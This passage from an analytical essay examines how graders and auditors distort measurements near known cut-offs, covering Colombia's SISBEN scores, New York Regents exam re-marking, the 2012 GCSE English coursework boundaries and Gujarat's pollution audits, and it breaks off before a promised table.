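But c does not appear in the expression for interviews, so easier cheating cannot explain why the pre-election spikes in interviews disappeared. Something else must have changed too. Camacho and Conover note that people were gradually learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview. That would have made interviews less useful to politicians and altered scores more useful, so some of the break may be due to what voters learned rather than to officials' knowledge of the formula.

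The break was sudden, which still favours the formula as the explanation. Public understanding probably spread over several years, while the estimate rose from 0.02 to 0.87 in one year. Either the formula or public understanding could explain the continued growth until 2001. The training presentation may also have made the cut-off itself clearer to officials who had paid it little attention. Camacho and Conover describe the cut-off as known, but officials may have had little interest in a rule they could look up until they had an easy way to use it.

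The case is good evidence that knowing a cut-off has little effect on scores when graders cannot easily tell what would move a case across it. It is weaker evidence on how much of the later break the formula caused. If the planning department had given the formula to half of the municipalities a year early, a break in only those municipalities would have been hard to attribute to voters or the economy.

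### Hiding the formula again

The government introduced a second version of SISBEN in 2003, with new questions and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. The cut-offs for later versions were public, according to *Experimenting with poverty* (Lopez, 2020), written for the Colombian digital-rights organisation Fundación Karisma. When Karisma asked how the fourth version predicted people's incomes, the planning department refused to explain, partly because disclosure might lead to fraudulent changes in the database.

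Even when the formula is secret, people can guess that a poorer-sounding answer will help. Camacho and Conover cite research by Bottia and colleagues (2008) that documents manipulation by individuals under the second version. Under the third, according to Lopez, the share of people scoring below 50 rose while measured poverty fell. The planning department later flagged 653,000 records because the people in them seemed to have high incomes or to be dead. Some of these records may just have been out of date.

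A public cut-off can also prompt people who have no score to get one. In October 2014 the government announced university scholarships for students with high exam marks and a SISBEN score below a published line. Londoño-Vélez, Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Targeting Social Assistance*, found that the share of exam candidates with a SISBEN score rose from 59% in 2012 to 67% in 2015. They do not call this manipulation, and many families may have registered for benefits they were entitled to. The share of all candidates below the line rose from 45% in 2012 to 57% in 2015. It had already reached 53% among those who sat the 2014 exam, which took place before the announcement, so the scholarships can explain only part of the increase.

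## New York's Regents exams, where near misses were marked again

Officials in Colombia could aim precisely at the cut-off only once they had the formula. Teachers marking New York's high-school exit exams had an equivalent every year, a chart that converted the marks on a paper into a final score out of 100. Only graders saw the chart, so students could hardly aim for an exact score, but a teacher could work out how many more marks a finished paper needed to pass.

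New York State's Regents Examinations cover five core subjects: English, maths, science, US history and global history. Until reforms between 2011 and 2013, teachers marked exams from their own school, though not always from their own classes. Students who scored at least 65 in all five subjects qualified for a Regents diploma. Those who entered high school before the autumn of 2005 could get a lesser "local" diploma with at least 55 in each subject. The state then raised that requirement for each new year group, and most students who entered from 2008 onwards needed 65 in all five.

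The teachers knew where the cut-offs were and what would happen to a student who fell short, and they often knew the student too. *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations* (Dee, Jacob and McCrary, 2011) reports that in June 2009, 6,412 students across the state scored 65 in US history and only 395 scored 64, a ratio of about 16 to one. The equivalent ratio in England's phonics check was about four to one at its worst.

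### How many scores teachers raised

To count the raised scores, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, had to estimate how many papers would have received each score if graders had ignored the cut-offs. They used 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took from 2004 to 2010, and counted only first attempts so that resits could not create a spike. For each subject and sitting, they fitted this equation to F(s), the share of papers with score s:

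F(s) = π₀ + π₁s + π₂s² + … + π₆s⁶ + λ(s) + error

The terms in π form a smooth curve. The term λ(s) is zero except near a cut-off, where it takes a separate value for each score, so the suspect scores don't affect the curve. If the curve predicts that 2% of papers should score 65 and 5% do, λ(65) is 3 percentage points. Just below the cut-off, λ should be negative, because papers are missing. Dee and colleagues estimated the share of papers whose scores teachers had raised by averaging the share missing below the cut-off and the surplus at or just above it.

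The marking rules determined in advance which scores were suspect, whereas analysts using this method often have to guess from the shape of the data. The suspect range started at 50 or 60, because schools often re-marked papers from there up to the cut-off. It ended at the highest score a failing paper could reach with one more mark. In maths and science that was usually exactly 55 or 65, but one more mark on an English essay typically added four points to the final score. In June 2009, for example, a student with 17 correct multiple-choice answers and 15 essay marks scored 63, and a sixteenth essay mark would have raised the score to 67.

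If the range is right, the number of papers missing below the pass mark should roughly equal the surplus at or above it. The two did roughly match, although the equation does not force them to. The state's tests for younger children also had important cut-offs, but they were marked centrally, and their scores showed no similar gap or surplus around the cut-offs.

Teachers raised an estimated 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cut-off, or about 6% of all papers. The share of near misses they raised ranged from 24% at the 10th-percentile school to 56% at the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a share close to zero. A student with a score of 63 could therefore be more than twice as likely to pass at one school as at another. Neither student poverty nor ethnic mix explained much of the difference between schools.

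The earlier statewide analysis found that, as a share of all papers, manipulation was about twice as common in New York City as in the rest of the state. But the gap was much smaller among students near the cut-offs. In US history, 28% of these students in the city had inflated scores, against 23% elsewhere. City teachers were somewhat more generous, and they also had many more borderline students.

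The 6% figure probably understates how much schools inflated scores, because it leaves out any leniency they showed to all students. Dee and colleagues noted in 2011 that when state experts re-marked a random sample of papers from June 2005, they gave 80% of them a lower score than the school had. The experts may have been unusually strict, but the state's auditors also concluded that local marking errors tended to inflate results.

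### A second marking for papers that just failed

In maths and science, the state's own rules drew teachers' attention to near misses by requiring schools to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64. Different teachers had to read the written answers the second time. Principals could order the same for papers between 50 and 54. The stated purpose was accuracy, but papers that had just passed did not get a second marking. Re-marking only the papers that fell short raises the pass rate even if every grader is honest.

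Suppose a paper deserves 63, and each marking adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The paper has a 25% chance of getting the 65 it needs to pass. Suppose also that any first mark of at least 60 but below 65 is replaced by a second mark. The first mark falls in that range 59% of the time, and a quarter of those papers pass on the second marking. This raises the overall chance of passing from 25% to 40%.

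| Score the paper deserves | Chance of passing with one marking | With first marks from 60 up to 65 replaced | With first marks from 60 up to 70 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 9% | 14% | 6% |
| 63 | 25% | 40% | 22% |
| 65 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 67 | 75% | 93% | 78% |

The rule protects students who deserve to pass. A paper worth 67 fails 7% of the time instead of 25%. But the rule also passes many more papers that deserve to fail, so its effect is similar to lowering the pass mark. Re-marking the narrow passes as well, as in the last column, reduces both kinds of mistake.

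The chance of passing would still be 40% if the school kept whichever mark was higher, since any first mark in that range is a fail. It would be greater than 40% if the second teacher went through the paper answer by answer, sometimes adding marks but never removing any. In 2011 Dee and colleagues suggested that teachers might do this unconsciously because they don't want to harm the student. Partly for this reason, Dee and colleagues did not treat the pattern as definitive evidence of cheating.

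Honest re-marking cannot explain most of what happened, though, because second marks would scatter. In the example, 16% of them would fall below 60, and fewer than four in ten of the passing marks would be between 65 and 66. The data would then show too few papers from 60 to 64 and extra papers on both sides of that range. In the real maths and science scores, almost all the extra papers were exactly at the cut-offs, and there were no extra papers just below 50, where re-marking papers from 50 to 54 should have left some.

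The English scores are even harder to explain by honest error. One extra essay mark raises a paper from 60 to 64, or from 64 to 68. Graders correcting real mistakes would have moved papers into 64 as well as out of it, so 64 should have been less depleted than 61, 62 or 63, but if anything it was more depleted. Teachers seem to have left papers at 60 alone because those needed two extra marks to pass.

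Dee and colleagues call the re-marking manipulation because teachers corrected only the errors that hurt students and stopped as soon as the student passed. Those errors may still have been real, since any essay might deserve another mark. But at least some of the manipulation went beyond generous reading. Scores on the June 2001 chemistry exam, which had only multiple-choice questions, also jumped at 55 and 65, though by less than in similar exams.

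A second reader can correct a first reader's mistakes only by judging independently, but in New York the second reader could infer from being asked to re-mark a paper that it had narrowly failed. Using more graders did not prevent manipulation either. Two teachers separately marked each English essay, while one teacher marked each written answer in maths, yet near misses were more likely to pass in English. Double marking guards against one unusually severe or lenient teacher, but it does little when both want the student to pass.

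### Ending the re-marking, then moving the papers

On 2 February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the scores. In May the Board of Regents banned schools from re-marking papers that had narrowly failed, in time for the June exams. The ban covered every subject. "Scrubbing", as people called the practice, had spread beyond maths and science to most subjects, according to International Business Times' *New York Ends Practice of Scrubbing Regents*.

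In October 2011 the Board decided that, starting in January 2013, teachers could no longer mark their own students' papers. New York City began moving papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. In June 2012, 164 of the 330 high schools in the study piloted this system, and by June 2013 all of them used it.

| June exams | Marking rules | Near misses raised, pilot schools | Near misses raised, other schools |
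|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-marking allowed | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | No re-marking, central marking for pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | No re-marking, central marking for all | 0.6% | 1.4% |

These figures from Dee and colleagues cover only the cut-off at 65, which by 2010 was the one that mattered to nearly all students, so the figure in the first row is well above the 44% average for both cut-offs.

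Manipulation fell by almost 80% in 2011, but the ban on re-marking may not explain the whole drop. The newspaper reports had appeared four months earlier, and teachers knew that outsiders could see a spike at 65. The State Education Department had also begun to rank schools by their risk of irregular marking, using the shares of students who scored 60 to 64 and 65 to 69, according to the New York State Comptroller (2011). Even without the ban, teachers might have stopped raising scores for fear of an investigation. If fear was the main reason, some manipulation might have returned as the scandal faded, but it hardly changed between 2011 and 2012 in the schools that still marked their own papers.

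The pilot is better evidence because both groups of schools had the same publicity and the same ban. City officials said they had not targeted particular schools, and the two groups had similar earlier test results. Manipulation fell from 17% to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero in the pilot schools, but only from 13% to 12% in the others. The effect of central marking alone is less clear, because no school combined it with the old re-marking rule.

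Teachers at the central sites still knew that 65 was the pass mark and that students needed it to graduate. So graders can know both the threshold and the stakes without producing a spike. But these teachers were now marking strangers, and their own schools gained nothing from a pass.

Central marking may also have made near misses harder to recognise. According to *Regents grading accuracy questioned*, an article in the school newspaper The Classic, a company scanned the papers and teachers saw them without the student's or school's name. If teachers saw only the written answers, without the multiple-choice score, they could not have told which papers were close to 65, much like Colombian officials before the formula's release. A test that isolated the effect of personal connection would have to show central graders each paper's total without telling them whose paper it was.

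New York left the pass mark public. It could have kept teachers as markers and hidden the pass mark from them, as England did with its phonics check. In 2011 Dee and colleagues had suggested that schools could report raw marks without knowing exactly how the state would convert them, or exchange papers with a neighbouring school. New York State Education Department's *Directions for Scoring Regents Examinations* (2026) still give the pass mark as 65 and forbid re-marking written answers "regardless of the final examination score". Schools may only check that they have added up and converted the marks correctly.

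The statewide rules separate teachers from students less strictly than New York City's central sites did. Teachers may not mark the papers of students they currently teach for that exam, but others in the same school may, including a student's homeroom teacher or their algebra teacher from the year before. These teachers can know the student and want the school to do well, so the pilot's results do not show that the present rule would remove manipulation completely.

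### Helping students or helping the school

Teachers had several possible reasons to raise a score. The state and the city both rated schools partly on Regents results, and some schools could earn bonuses for their staff. Dee and colleagues tested whether manipulation was more common where this pressure was stronger.

| Pressure on the school | Near misses raised under more pressure | Near misses raised under less pressure |
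|---|---|---|
| After or before the rating systems began | 42% | 60% |
| Missed or met the federal target the previous year | 44% | 44% |
| City grade of D or F, or of A or B | 43% | 42% |
| Offered a staff bonus or not | 41% | 44% |

The bonus comparison is the most convincing because schools were chosen for the scheme at random. A school that met its target could receive up to $3,000 for every unionised member of staff. But the target also depended on attendance, course credits and graduation, so one extra pass had little effect on any teacher's income. The experiment shows that this bonus did not increase manipulation, but a larger or more direct reward might have.

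Dee and colleagues found little sign of institutional pressure, so they favour the explanation that teachers acted out of altruism, to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Failing would have kept some students from graduating, but teachers also raised 37% of near misses at the 65 cutoff in optional exams such as physics and advanced maths, where failing might instead keep a student from earning a more prestigious diploma.

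The fading spike at 55 also supports the altruism explanation. Manipulation there had dropped greatly by 2010, when hardly any students could still use a 55 to graduate. Teachers still knew the cut-off, but reaching it no longer did much for the student. It could still help the school, because the state's rating formula for English and maths gave as much credit for moving a student from 54 to 55 as from 64 to 65. A school interested only in that formula would have kept raising scores at both cut-offs. The evidence is not conclusive, because ratings also counted graduation, and a 55 now rarely helped with that. But it does suggest that knowing a threshold affects graders much less when little is at stake for the student. There were also small spikes at 75 and 85, scores that mattered for some college courses but not for graduating.

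Manipulation was also tied more to particular groups of teachers than to whole schools. A school's manipulation rate in one history exam predicted its rate in the other well, probably because the same teachers marked both, but predicted its rate in most other subjects poorly. A department that kept all its teachers between 2004–2006 and 2007–2009 would be expected to keep about nine-tenths of its difference in manipulation rate from other departments, while one that replaced them all would keep hardly any. School-wide rules or incentives would not naturally produce this pattern.

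Within the same school, the teachers were also less likely to raise a near miss for a student with a disciplinary record or more than 20 absences. They raised 47% of near misses by white and Asian students and 43% of those by black and Hispanic students, a gap partly due to differences between schools.

The case for altruism rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because the data do not show who marked each paper. Some teachers may have wanted to avoid teaching the same student again or arguing with a parent. Others may have followed their department's custom without much thought. Dee and colleagues describe the practice as possibly a "cultural norm". The end of manipulation at the central sites is consistent with altruism and with these other motives, since teachers there marked strangers' papers and would not have to teach those students again or face their parents.

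### What the extra marks did for students

Dee and colleagues used the reforms to test whether raising a score had helped students. They compared students who scored around 65 before and after 2011, using students with higher scores to account for other changes over time. After the reforms, borderline students were 27 percentage points less likely to pass on the first attempt and 4.6 points less likely to graduate. The reforms should have affected only the students whose scores teachers would otherwise have raised. Dividing 4.6 by 27 therefore gives the effect per affected student, which means a raised score increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points.

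It also reduced the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 5 points, but it is plausible because students who fail a maths exam have to study the material again, and some then do well enough to continue with harder courses. After the reforms, more borderline students retook the exam and scored at least 75, well above what they needed to pass.

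About half of the students whose scores were no longer raised passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma, so the extra marks would mainly have spared them a resit. Dee and colleagues estimate that manipulation produced about 1,000 additional graduates a year across the city. A teacher looking at a 63 could not easily have known whether the student would drop out after failing or would benefit from learning the subject properly.

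## GCSE English in 2012, where teachers marked to a boundary that then rose

In 2012, English teachers in England had to mark their pupils' coursework before the exam boards had decided how many marks a grade C would take, whereas the teachers who marked Regents exams in New York knew that 65 was a pass. Many teachers in England assumed that the boundary for a C would be about the same as in January. In June the boards set most of the boundaries higher, and some pupils whose teachers had been confident of a C got a D.

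GCSEs are the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. In 2012 the grades ran from A* down to G. That summer the exam boards awarded new GCSEs in English and English Language for the first time. A written exam carried 40% of the marks. The other 60% came from "controlled assessment", coursework that pupils did in class under supervision and that their own teachers marked. A third of this coursework was speaking and listening, which left nothing to re-mark.

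Pupils needed a C for many courses and jobs. The government's main measures of a school counted pupils with at least five GCSEs at C or above, and one of those measures required English and maths to be among the five. According to Ofqual's *GCSE English 2012* (2012), the exam regulator's fuller report on that summer's results, 46% of headteachers felt "almost constant pressure" from national government to improve GCSE results.

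### Working out the mark a pupil needed

The new qualifications let teachers calculate, for the first time, how many marks each pupil still needed for a C. Pupils could take the units at different times, as long as at least 40% of the assessment came at the end, and most schools left coursework until last. The exam boards converted the marks for each unit to a common scale, which allowed for differences in difficulty, and added up these "uniform marks" to get the grade. So a teacher could subtract a pupil's uniform marks for the exam from the total needed for a C, then use the January boundaries to convert the remainder into a coursework mark.

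Suppose a pupil taking English Language scores 41 on the easier version of the exam in January, when a C needs 43. This example uses the boundaries of AQA, the largest board, with 62% of entries, and simplifies the uniform marks. An overall C needs 180 out of 300 uniform marks, made up of 72 for the exam, 36 for speaking and listening and 72 for written coursework. Near the boundary, each mark is worth two uniform marks in the exam and written coursework, and one in speaking and listening.

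The pupil is two marks short in the exam, which gives 68 uniform marks, and needs another 112 for a C. A speaking mark of 25, exactly on the January boundary, provides 36 of these. The other 76 must come from the written coursework. That is four more than a bare C provides, so the teacher needs to be able to give the coursework 45 instead of 43.

| Unit | Pupil's mark | January boundary for a C | Uniform marks the teacher expects | June boundary for a C | Uniform marks the pupil gets |
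|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, taken in January | 41 out of 80 | 43 | 68 | Does not apply | 68 |
| Speaking and listening | 25 out of 45 | 25 | 36 | 28 | 33 |
| Written coursework | 45 out of 80 | 43 | 76 | 46 | 70 |
| Total | | | 180 (a C) | | 171 (a D) |

AQA raised both coursework boundaries by three marks in June, so this pupil loses nine uniform marks and the C. It also raised the boundary for written coursework in the other qualification, English, by three marks, from 51 to 54 out of 90. OCR, a smaller board, raised every coursework boundary by three or four marks. Edexcel left one of its coursework boundaries unchanged but raised another by ten marks, from 55 to 65 out of 96.

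AQA's boundary for the easier exam paper also rose, from 43 to 53 marks, and this caused much of the anger. But the rise provides little evidence about teachers' marking, because outside examiners mark the exam and the questions differ each time.

It is not clear how many pupils lost a C because of the coursework boundaries. The Guardian's *GCSE English students lose court battle* (2013) refers to hopes that "tens of thousands" might have their grades raised. Ofqual thought it impossible to identify which pupils would have got different results if their schools had not relied on the January boundaries. It did estimate that almost one in three of all pupils had taken AQA's easier exam paper in January and submitted coursework in June, and that 85% of them would have got a C with the January coursework boundary. Ofqual compares this with the 64% of all pupils who got a C, but the two groups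 are different, so the rise in the boundary may not explain the whole gap.

### Marks that clustered around the wrong boundary

Ofqual looked for signs of this calculation among pupils who had taken the exam early, nearly half of each board's entry. It compared each pupil's uniform marks from coursework with the number that pupil needed for a C. Under the January boundaries, the number of pupils taking AQA's English Language peaked comfortably above the mark needed for a C, with further peaks at other grades. In English, which weaker pupils tended to take, the only peak was around C. When Ofqual applied the June boundaries instead, many more pupils had just missed a grade.

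These peaks are stronger evidence that teachers marked to the boundary than a spike at a single coursework mark would be. A pupil who did badly in the exam needed a higher coursework mark than one who did well, so a quirk of the mark scheme could not have brought both of them to just above the boundary. After the boundaries rose, marks were bunched on the failing side, which is hard to explain unless teachers had been aiming at the old boundary.

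Some teachers seem to have skipped the calculation and marked to the January boundary for the coursework unit itself. AQA identified five schools that showed this pattern, which together entered 767 pupils for English Language. None of them got 42 for written coursework, while 69 got 43. Because AQA chose these schools for showing the pattern, their results can't show how common it was. Ofqual found the clustering much stronger for whole qualifications than for single units.

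Teachers could have produced some of the clustering without giving any undeserved marks. Schools told Ofqual's interviewers that they worked on a borderline pupil's English until the pupil had a "safe C", then moved the pupil to another subject such as maths. If teachers stop helping once the work is good enough, many pupils will finish just above the boundary with marks they have earned. This resembles a sampling shift, because the boundary determines when the work stops.

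But a teacher cannot easily coach an essay to exactly 43 marks, and coaching probably does not explain why five schools had nobody on 42. One of Edexcel's senior moderators, who check teachers' marking, also reported that some schools seemed to have marked accurately and then changed the marks "to push the candidates into what they thought were grade boundaries".

Ofqual could have tested more directly whether knowing the boundary affected teachers' marking by comparing the other boards with WJEC. This Welsh board, which had a fifth of the entries in England, offered no coursework units before June 2012, so its teachers had no earlier boundary to aim at. Ofqual left WJEC out of the analysis for this reason, but a smooth distribution of marks there would have been strong evidence that the published boundaries caused the peaks at other boards.

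### Why moderation let the marks through

The exam boards checked teachers' marking. Each school sent between ten and twenty pieces of written coursework, and a moderator usually re-marked half of them. If the teacher's and moderator's marks for each piece differed by no more than 6% of the unit's maximum, the school's marks stood. For AQA's 80-mark unit the tolerance was five marks, so a teacher could raise a 40 to a 43 and stay within it. AQA judged 95% of schools within tolerance for English Language and 92% for English.

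At Ofqual's request, AQA re-examined a random sample of the schools whose marks it had accepted, and found clear evidence that the schools' marks tended to be higher than the moderators'. The tolerance allowed for ordinary disagreement about an essay, but didn't take into account whether the disagreements all went the same way. Suppose a teacher and a moderator typically differ by three marks on a single essay, in either direction. Over ten essays, their average difference should be within about one mark of zero most of the time. If the teacher's marks are three higher on average, chance is unlikely to explain it, even though every essay may be within tolerance.

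Moderators saw the teacher's marks and comments, and judged whether the teacher had applied the mark scheme properly rather than re-marking the work blind. A moderator who sees 45 beside a plausible comment may well settle on 43 when a fresh reading would have given 41. If so, comparing teachers' marks with moderators' marks understates how generous the teachers were.

Moderators also checked each unit separately, while teachers were aiming for an overall total. A mark of 45 looks unremarkable on its own, even if it is exactly what the pupil needed given their exam result. For speaking and listening, moderators visited only about a third of schools each year, and a school without a visit kept its marks.

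### Was the boundary rising or just wrong in January?

Ofqual's two reports give different weight to two possible reasons the boards had for raising the boundaries. Ofqual's *GCSE English Awards 2012* (2012), published in August, a week after the results, describes the January boundaries as "generous". Examiners had little work to go on when setting them, because only 2% of AQA's written coursework came in that January. In the November report, Ofqual instead said that the coursework boundaries rose because teachers' marks were inflated in June, though it conceded that examiners could have set some January boundaries differently.

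If the January boundary was too low, examiners would have had to raise it however accurately teachers marked. So the three-mark rise at AQA does not measure how much teachers inflated their marks.

The average mark for the same piece of coursework was higher in June than in January, which is consistent with teachers inflating marks. But the June pupils were a much larger group and had had several more months of teaching. AQA's check on moderated work is better evidence because it compares two readings of the same essay. A similar check from January would make it stronger. If teachers had always been two marks too generous, the January boundary would already have allowed for it, and only an increase in generosity since then would justify raising the boundary.

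Ofqual has strong evidence that many teachers worked towards the January boundaries and that schools' marks were too high on average, but much weaker evidence of how much of the rise the teachers caused.

### How generous marking can raise the next boundary

A grade boundary that depends on teachers' marks can keep rising. Suppose that work just good enough for a C is worth 43 on a careful reading, but most teachers give it 46. Examiners will find work marked 43, 44 or 45 below the standard and set the boundary at 46. Pupils of the generous teachers gain nothing, while a pupil whose teacher marked carefully gets a D for work that deserves a C. The next year, teachers who have seen this may aim a few marks above 46 to be safe. If enough of them do, examiners will find even work marked 48 below the standard and raise the boundary again.

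The boards' method for keeping standards steady made this worse for careful teachers. They aimed to give roughly the same share of pupils each grade as before, after allowing for pupils' test results at age 11. The share getting a C or above fell only from 65.4% to 63.9%, and Ofqual attributes all but 0.3 points of that to changes in who took the exam. When the total is nearly fixed, generous marking mostly moves Cs from one school to another. One teacher wrote on an online forum in February 2012 of being told "that we have to cheat because other schools will be doing so". Edexcel had warned some schools at training meetings that over-marking would push the boundaries up, but a school acting alone could not prevent that, and marking strictly would have put its own pupils at a disadvantage.

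Ofqual documented part of this cycle. Teachers used the January boundaries, and records of the boards' meetings show that examiners raised the June ones because they thought the marking was too generous. There is less evidence for the last step, in which teachers respond to a higher boundary by adding more marks. Several chief examiners recalled that marks for the old coursework tended to creep up when boundaries did. That suggests teachers were responding to the boundaries, but marks might also have risen because teachers had learned to teach the course better.

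Ofqual also argues that if the January boundaries had been as high as the June ones, the June boundaries would have been higher still. This was never tested. Teachers would have had to inflate weak work by more to reach the higher boundary, and some would surely not have done so.

Moderation would also have limited how far inflated marks could raise the boundary. On AQA's 80-mark unit, the board could lower a school's results if its marks were more than five above the moderator's, so inflation there could hardly push the boundary much more than five marks too high. Speaking and listening had no such limit in most schools. This is consistent with the ten-mark rise at Edexcel, which was in a unit where speaking and listening made up half the marks. But only about 700 pupils had taken that unit in January, so the earlier boundary may have been a poor estimate. The boundary for Edexcel's equivalent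 unit in English Language, which also gave half its marks to speaking and listening, rose by only four.

A rising boundary also makes grader drift harder to detect. When teachers trust a boundary, their marking produces a spike in the distribution of marks beside it, but once they expect it to move, some will add two marks and others five, spreading the spike into a hump that a test for bunching could miss. Graders could learn to add a margin in the same way wherever thresholds change between rounds, as AI developers' capability thresholds sometimes do.

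### The schools' reply and the Welsh regrade

Schools objected that they had done what the exam boards told them. Brian Lightman, who led the Association of School and College Leaders, said teachers had acted in good faith and used the approximate boundaries the boards had given them. He accepted that a boundary might move by a couple of marks, but said a change of ten or more "makes a mockery of the system" (Jarrett, 2012, in *Schools*, a briefing for members of Parliament).

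The consultancy Capgemini interviewed staff at 100 schools and colleges for Ofqual, and their accounts support much of this. One teacher had written down at an AQA meeting in November 2011 that 51 marks for coursework would be a C, but in June a C took 54. When other schools asked where the June boundaries would be, boards reportedly told them to refer to January's and use their judgement. Schools whose results had fallen were more willing to take part, so the interviews lean towards those with a grievance. They also rely on what teachers remembered after the results came out. Still, it is unlikely that so many teachers invented similar conversations.

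Most of these schools had also received a letter saying that the board accepted their coursework marks without adjustment. They took this to mean that their marking was accurate and their predicted grades were safe. Their confidence in the marking was understandable, since they did not necessarily know that the board would accept an essay marked five marks too high. But they were wrong to think the grades were safe, because moderators did not set the grade boundaries. The boards had warned in writing that boundaries could change, but Ofqual compares these warnings to pre-flight safety demonstrations, which hardly anyone listens to.

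The schools' argument shows that many teachers had good reason to rely on the January boundaries, but their marks could still have been wrong. A teacher may follow every instruction and still give a borderline essay 45 because the pupil needs that mark.

The schools could also point to Wales, where the government ordered WJEC to regrade its English Language results and about 2,300 pupils got higher grades. But the Welsh government was responding to a fall in the share of Welsh pupils getting a C or above, from 61.3% to 57.4%, which its report *GCSE English Language 2012* (2012) attributes to a statistical method built around pupils in England. About 95% of Welsh entries were with WJEC, which had no January coursework boundaries for teachers to rely on. The regrade therefore lends little support to the claim that English pupils should have had the January boundaries, though it did mean the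 same work could earn a C in Wales and a D in England.

### The court case and the changes to coursework

An alliance of pupils, schools, teaching unions and local authorities took Ofqual, AQA and Edexcel to the High Court. The alliance called the higher boundaries a "statistical fix" and an abuse of power, according to TES's *No regrading in English exam scandal*. In February 2013 the court ruled that the regulator and the boards had acted lawfully. It acknowledged unfairness but blamed the structure of the qualification. The court also found that the defendants had not given statistical predictions improper weight, as Rachel Kamm explained in Local Government Lawyer.

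The court had to decide whether the exam boards and Ofqual had acted lawfully, so its ruling does not settle whether teachers inflated their marks. Any remedy would have been unfair to someone, as Ofqual's *A week is a long time in education* (2013) acknowledges. Keeping the June boundaries hurt pupils who would have got a C for the same work in January. Restoring the January boundaries would have favoured the 2012 pupils over those of other years and rewarded the schools that marked most generously along with the rest.

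By then Ofqual had already told the boards to tighten moderation, starting with resits in November 2012. SecEd's *January 2013's English GCSE grade boundaries to be held back until June* reports that the boards withheld all grades for work submitted in January 2013 until they had marked the June work too. Pupils who took the exam that January got only raw marks, so teachers could no longer work out exactly how much coursework had to contribute. But pupils needed a C as much as before, and teachers still knew the June 2012 boundaries and could aim a few marks above them.

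Ofqual also confirmed that GCSEs in England would stop being modular, which would prevent pupils from taking the exam early and teachers from fitting the coursework to the result. Unlike New York City's reform, none of these changes gave the marking to teachers from other schools. In September 2012 Michael Gove, the education secretary, had proposed removing coursework from the core subjects, which would leave teachers with no marks to adjust.

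## Gujarat's pollution auditors and the legal limit

Unlike teachers in England and New York, who earned little or nothing by raising a mark, environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat got their fees from the factories whose pollution they measured. The auditors and the factories both knew the legal limits. In 2009 the state's regulator and a group of economists began a two-year experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of the factories in two regions. The limits stayed public, so the experiment tested the auditors' incentives and not the effect of hiding the limits.

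### Auditors whom the factory chose and paid

The audits go back to a 1995 lawsuit by farmers over effluent in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit, on top of inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

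An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the board. To keep auditors honest, the rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. But a factory could choose an auditor it expected to be lenient, and an auditor with that reputation could expect more work.

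The fees suggest that many auditors did not take all the measurements. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost about 40,000. The board considered the reports unreliable and did little with them. But it did act on its own inspectors' findings, and about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off in the year before the experiment. A factory over the limit therefore had good reason to want a favourable report.

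### Readings just under the limit

To check the accuracy of the ordinary audits, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the pollution again at a sample of factories. These visits, which they call back-checks, were unannounced. The staff measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods as the auditors.

The limit for one of the pollutants, suspended particulate matter (the fine particles and droplets in boiler smoke), was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of that limit at 73% of factories, but in the back-checks only 19% of factories were in that range. The auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

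Across all eight pollutants compared, 56% of the back-check readings were within the limit, against about 85% of the auditors' readings. About 29% of the auditors' readings therefore falsely showed compliance, which is roughly two-thirds of the 44% that were actually over the limit.

The auditors' readings alone could not have proved this. They might have clustered just under the limit because factories installed only enough equipment to meet it, or because the government set the limit where most factories could narrowly meet it. But in either case, the back-checks should have clustered there too.

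Factories also knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters only for the visit, in which case the auditor's low reading would have been accurate. This probably explains little of the gap, because factories in the experiment's reformed group also knew the dates, and the gap there nearly disappeared.

The false readings were spread over a range, whereas New York's exam scores had piled up at 65. An auditor who reported 149 for every client would have looked suspicious, but anything from about 113 to 150 passed without comment. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to report a reading just under the limit by default than to measure and document a very clean chimney. An auditor who did this may have had no evidence at all, while a teacher who gives a mumbled word the benefit of the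 doubt lowers the standard of evidence.

The engineering colleges must also have known the limits, since they audited the state's most polluting factories under the same scheme, but they had no fees from those factories to lose. The colleges' readings did not cluster, so knowing the limit was not enough to distort a measurement.

### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Some were randomly assigned to the reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways.

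The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but not where the next one would be.

The fourth change, pay for accuracy, came only in the second year. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues calculated

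difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the differences for water pollutants and for air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

An average like this reveals when an auditor habitually reports low readings. Moderators of GCSE coursework missed this kind of pattern because they checked only whether each mark was within tolerance. But an auditor could offset a false low reading for one pollutant in the average with a false high one for another.

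The table gives approximate results for the last audit season of the second year, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

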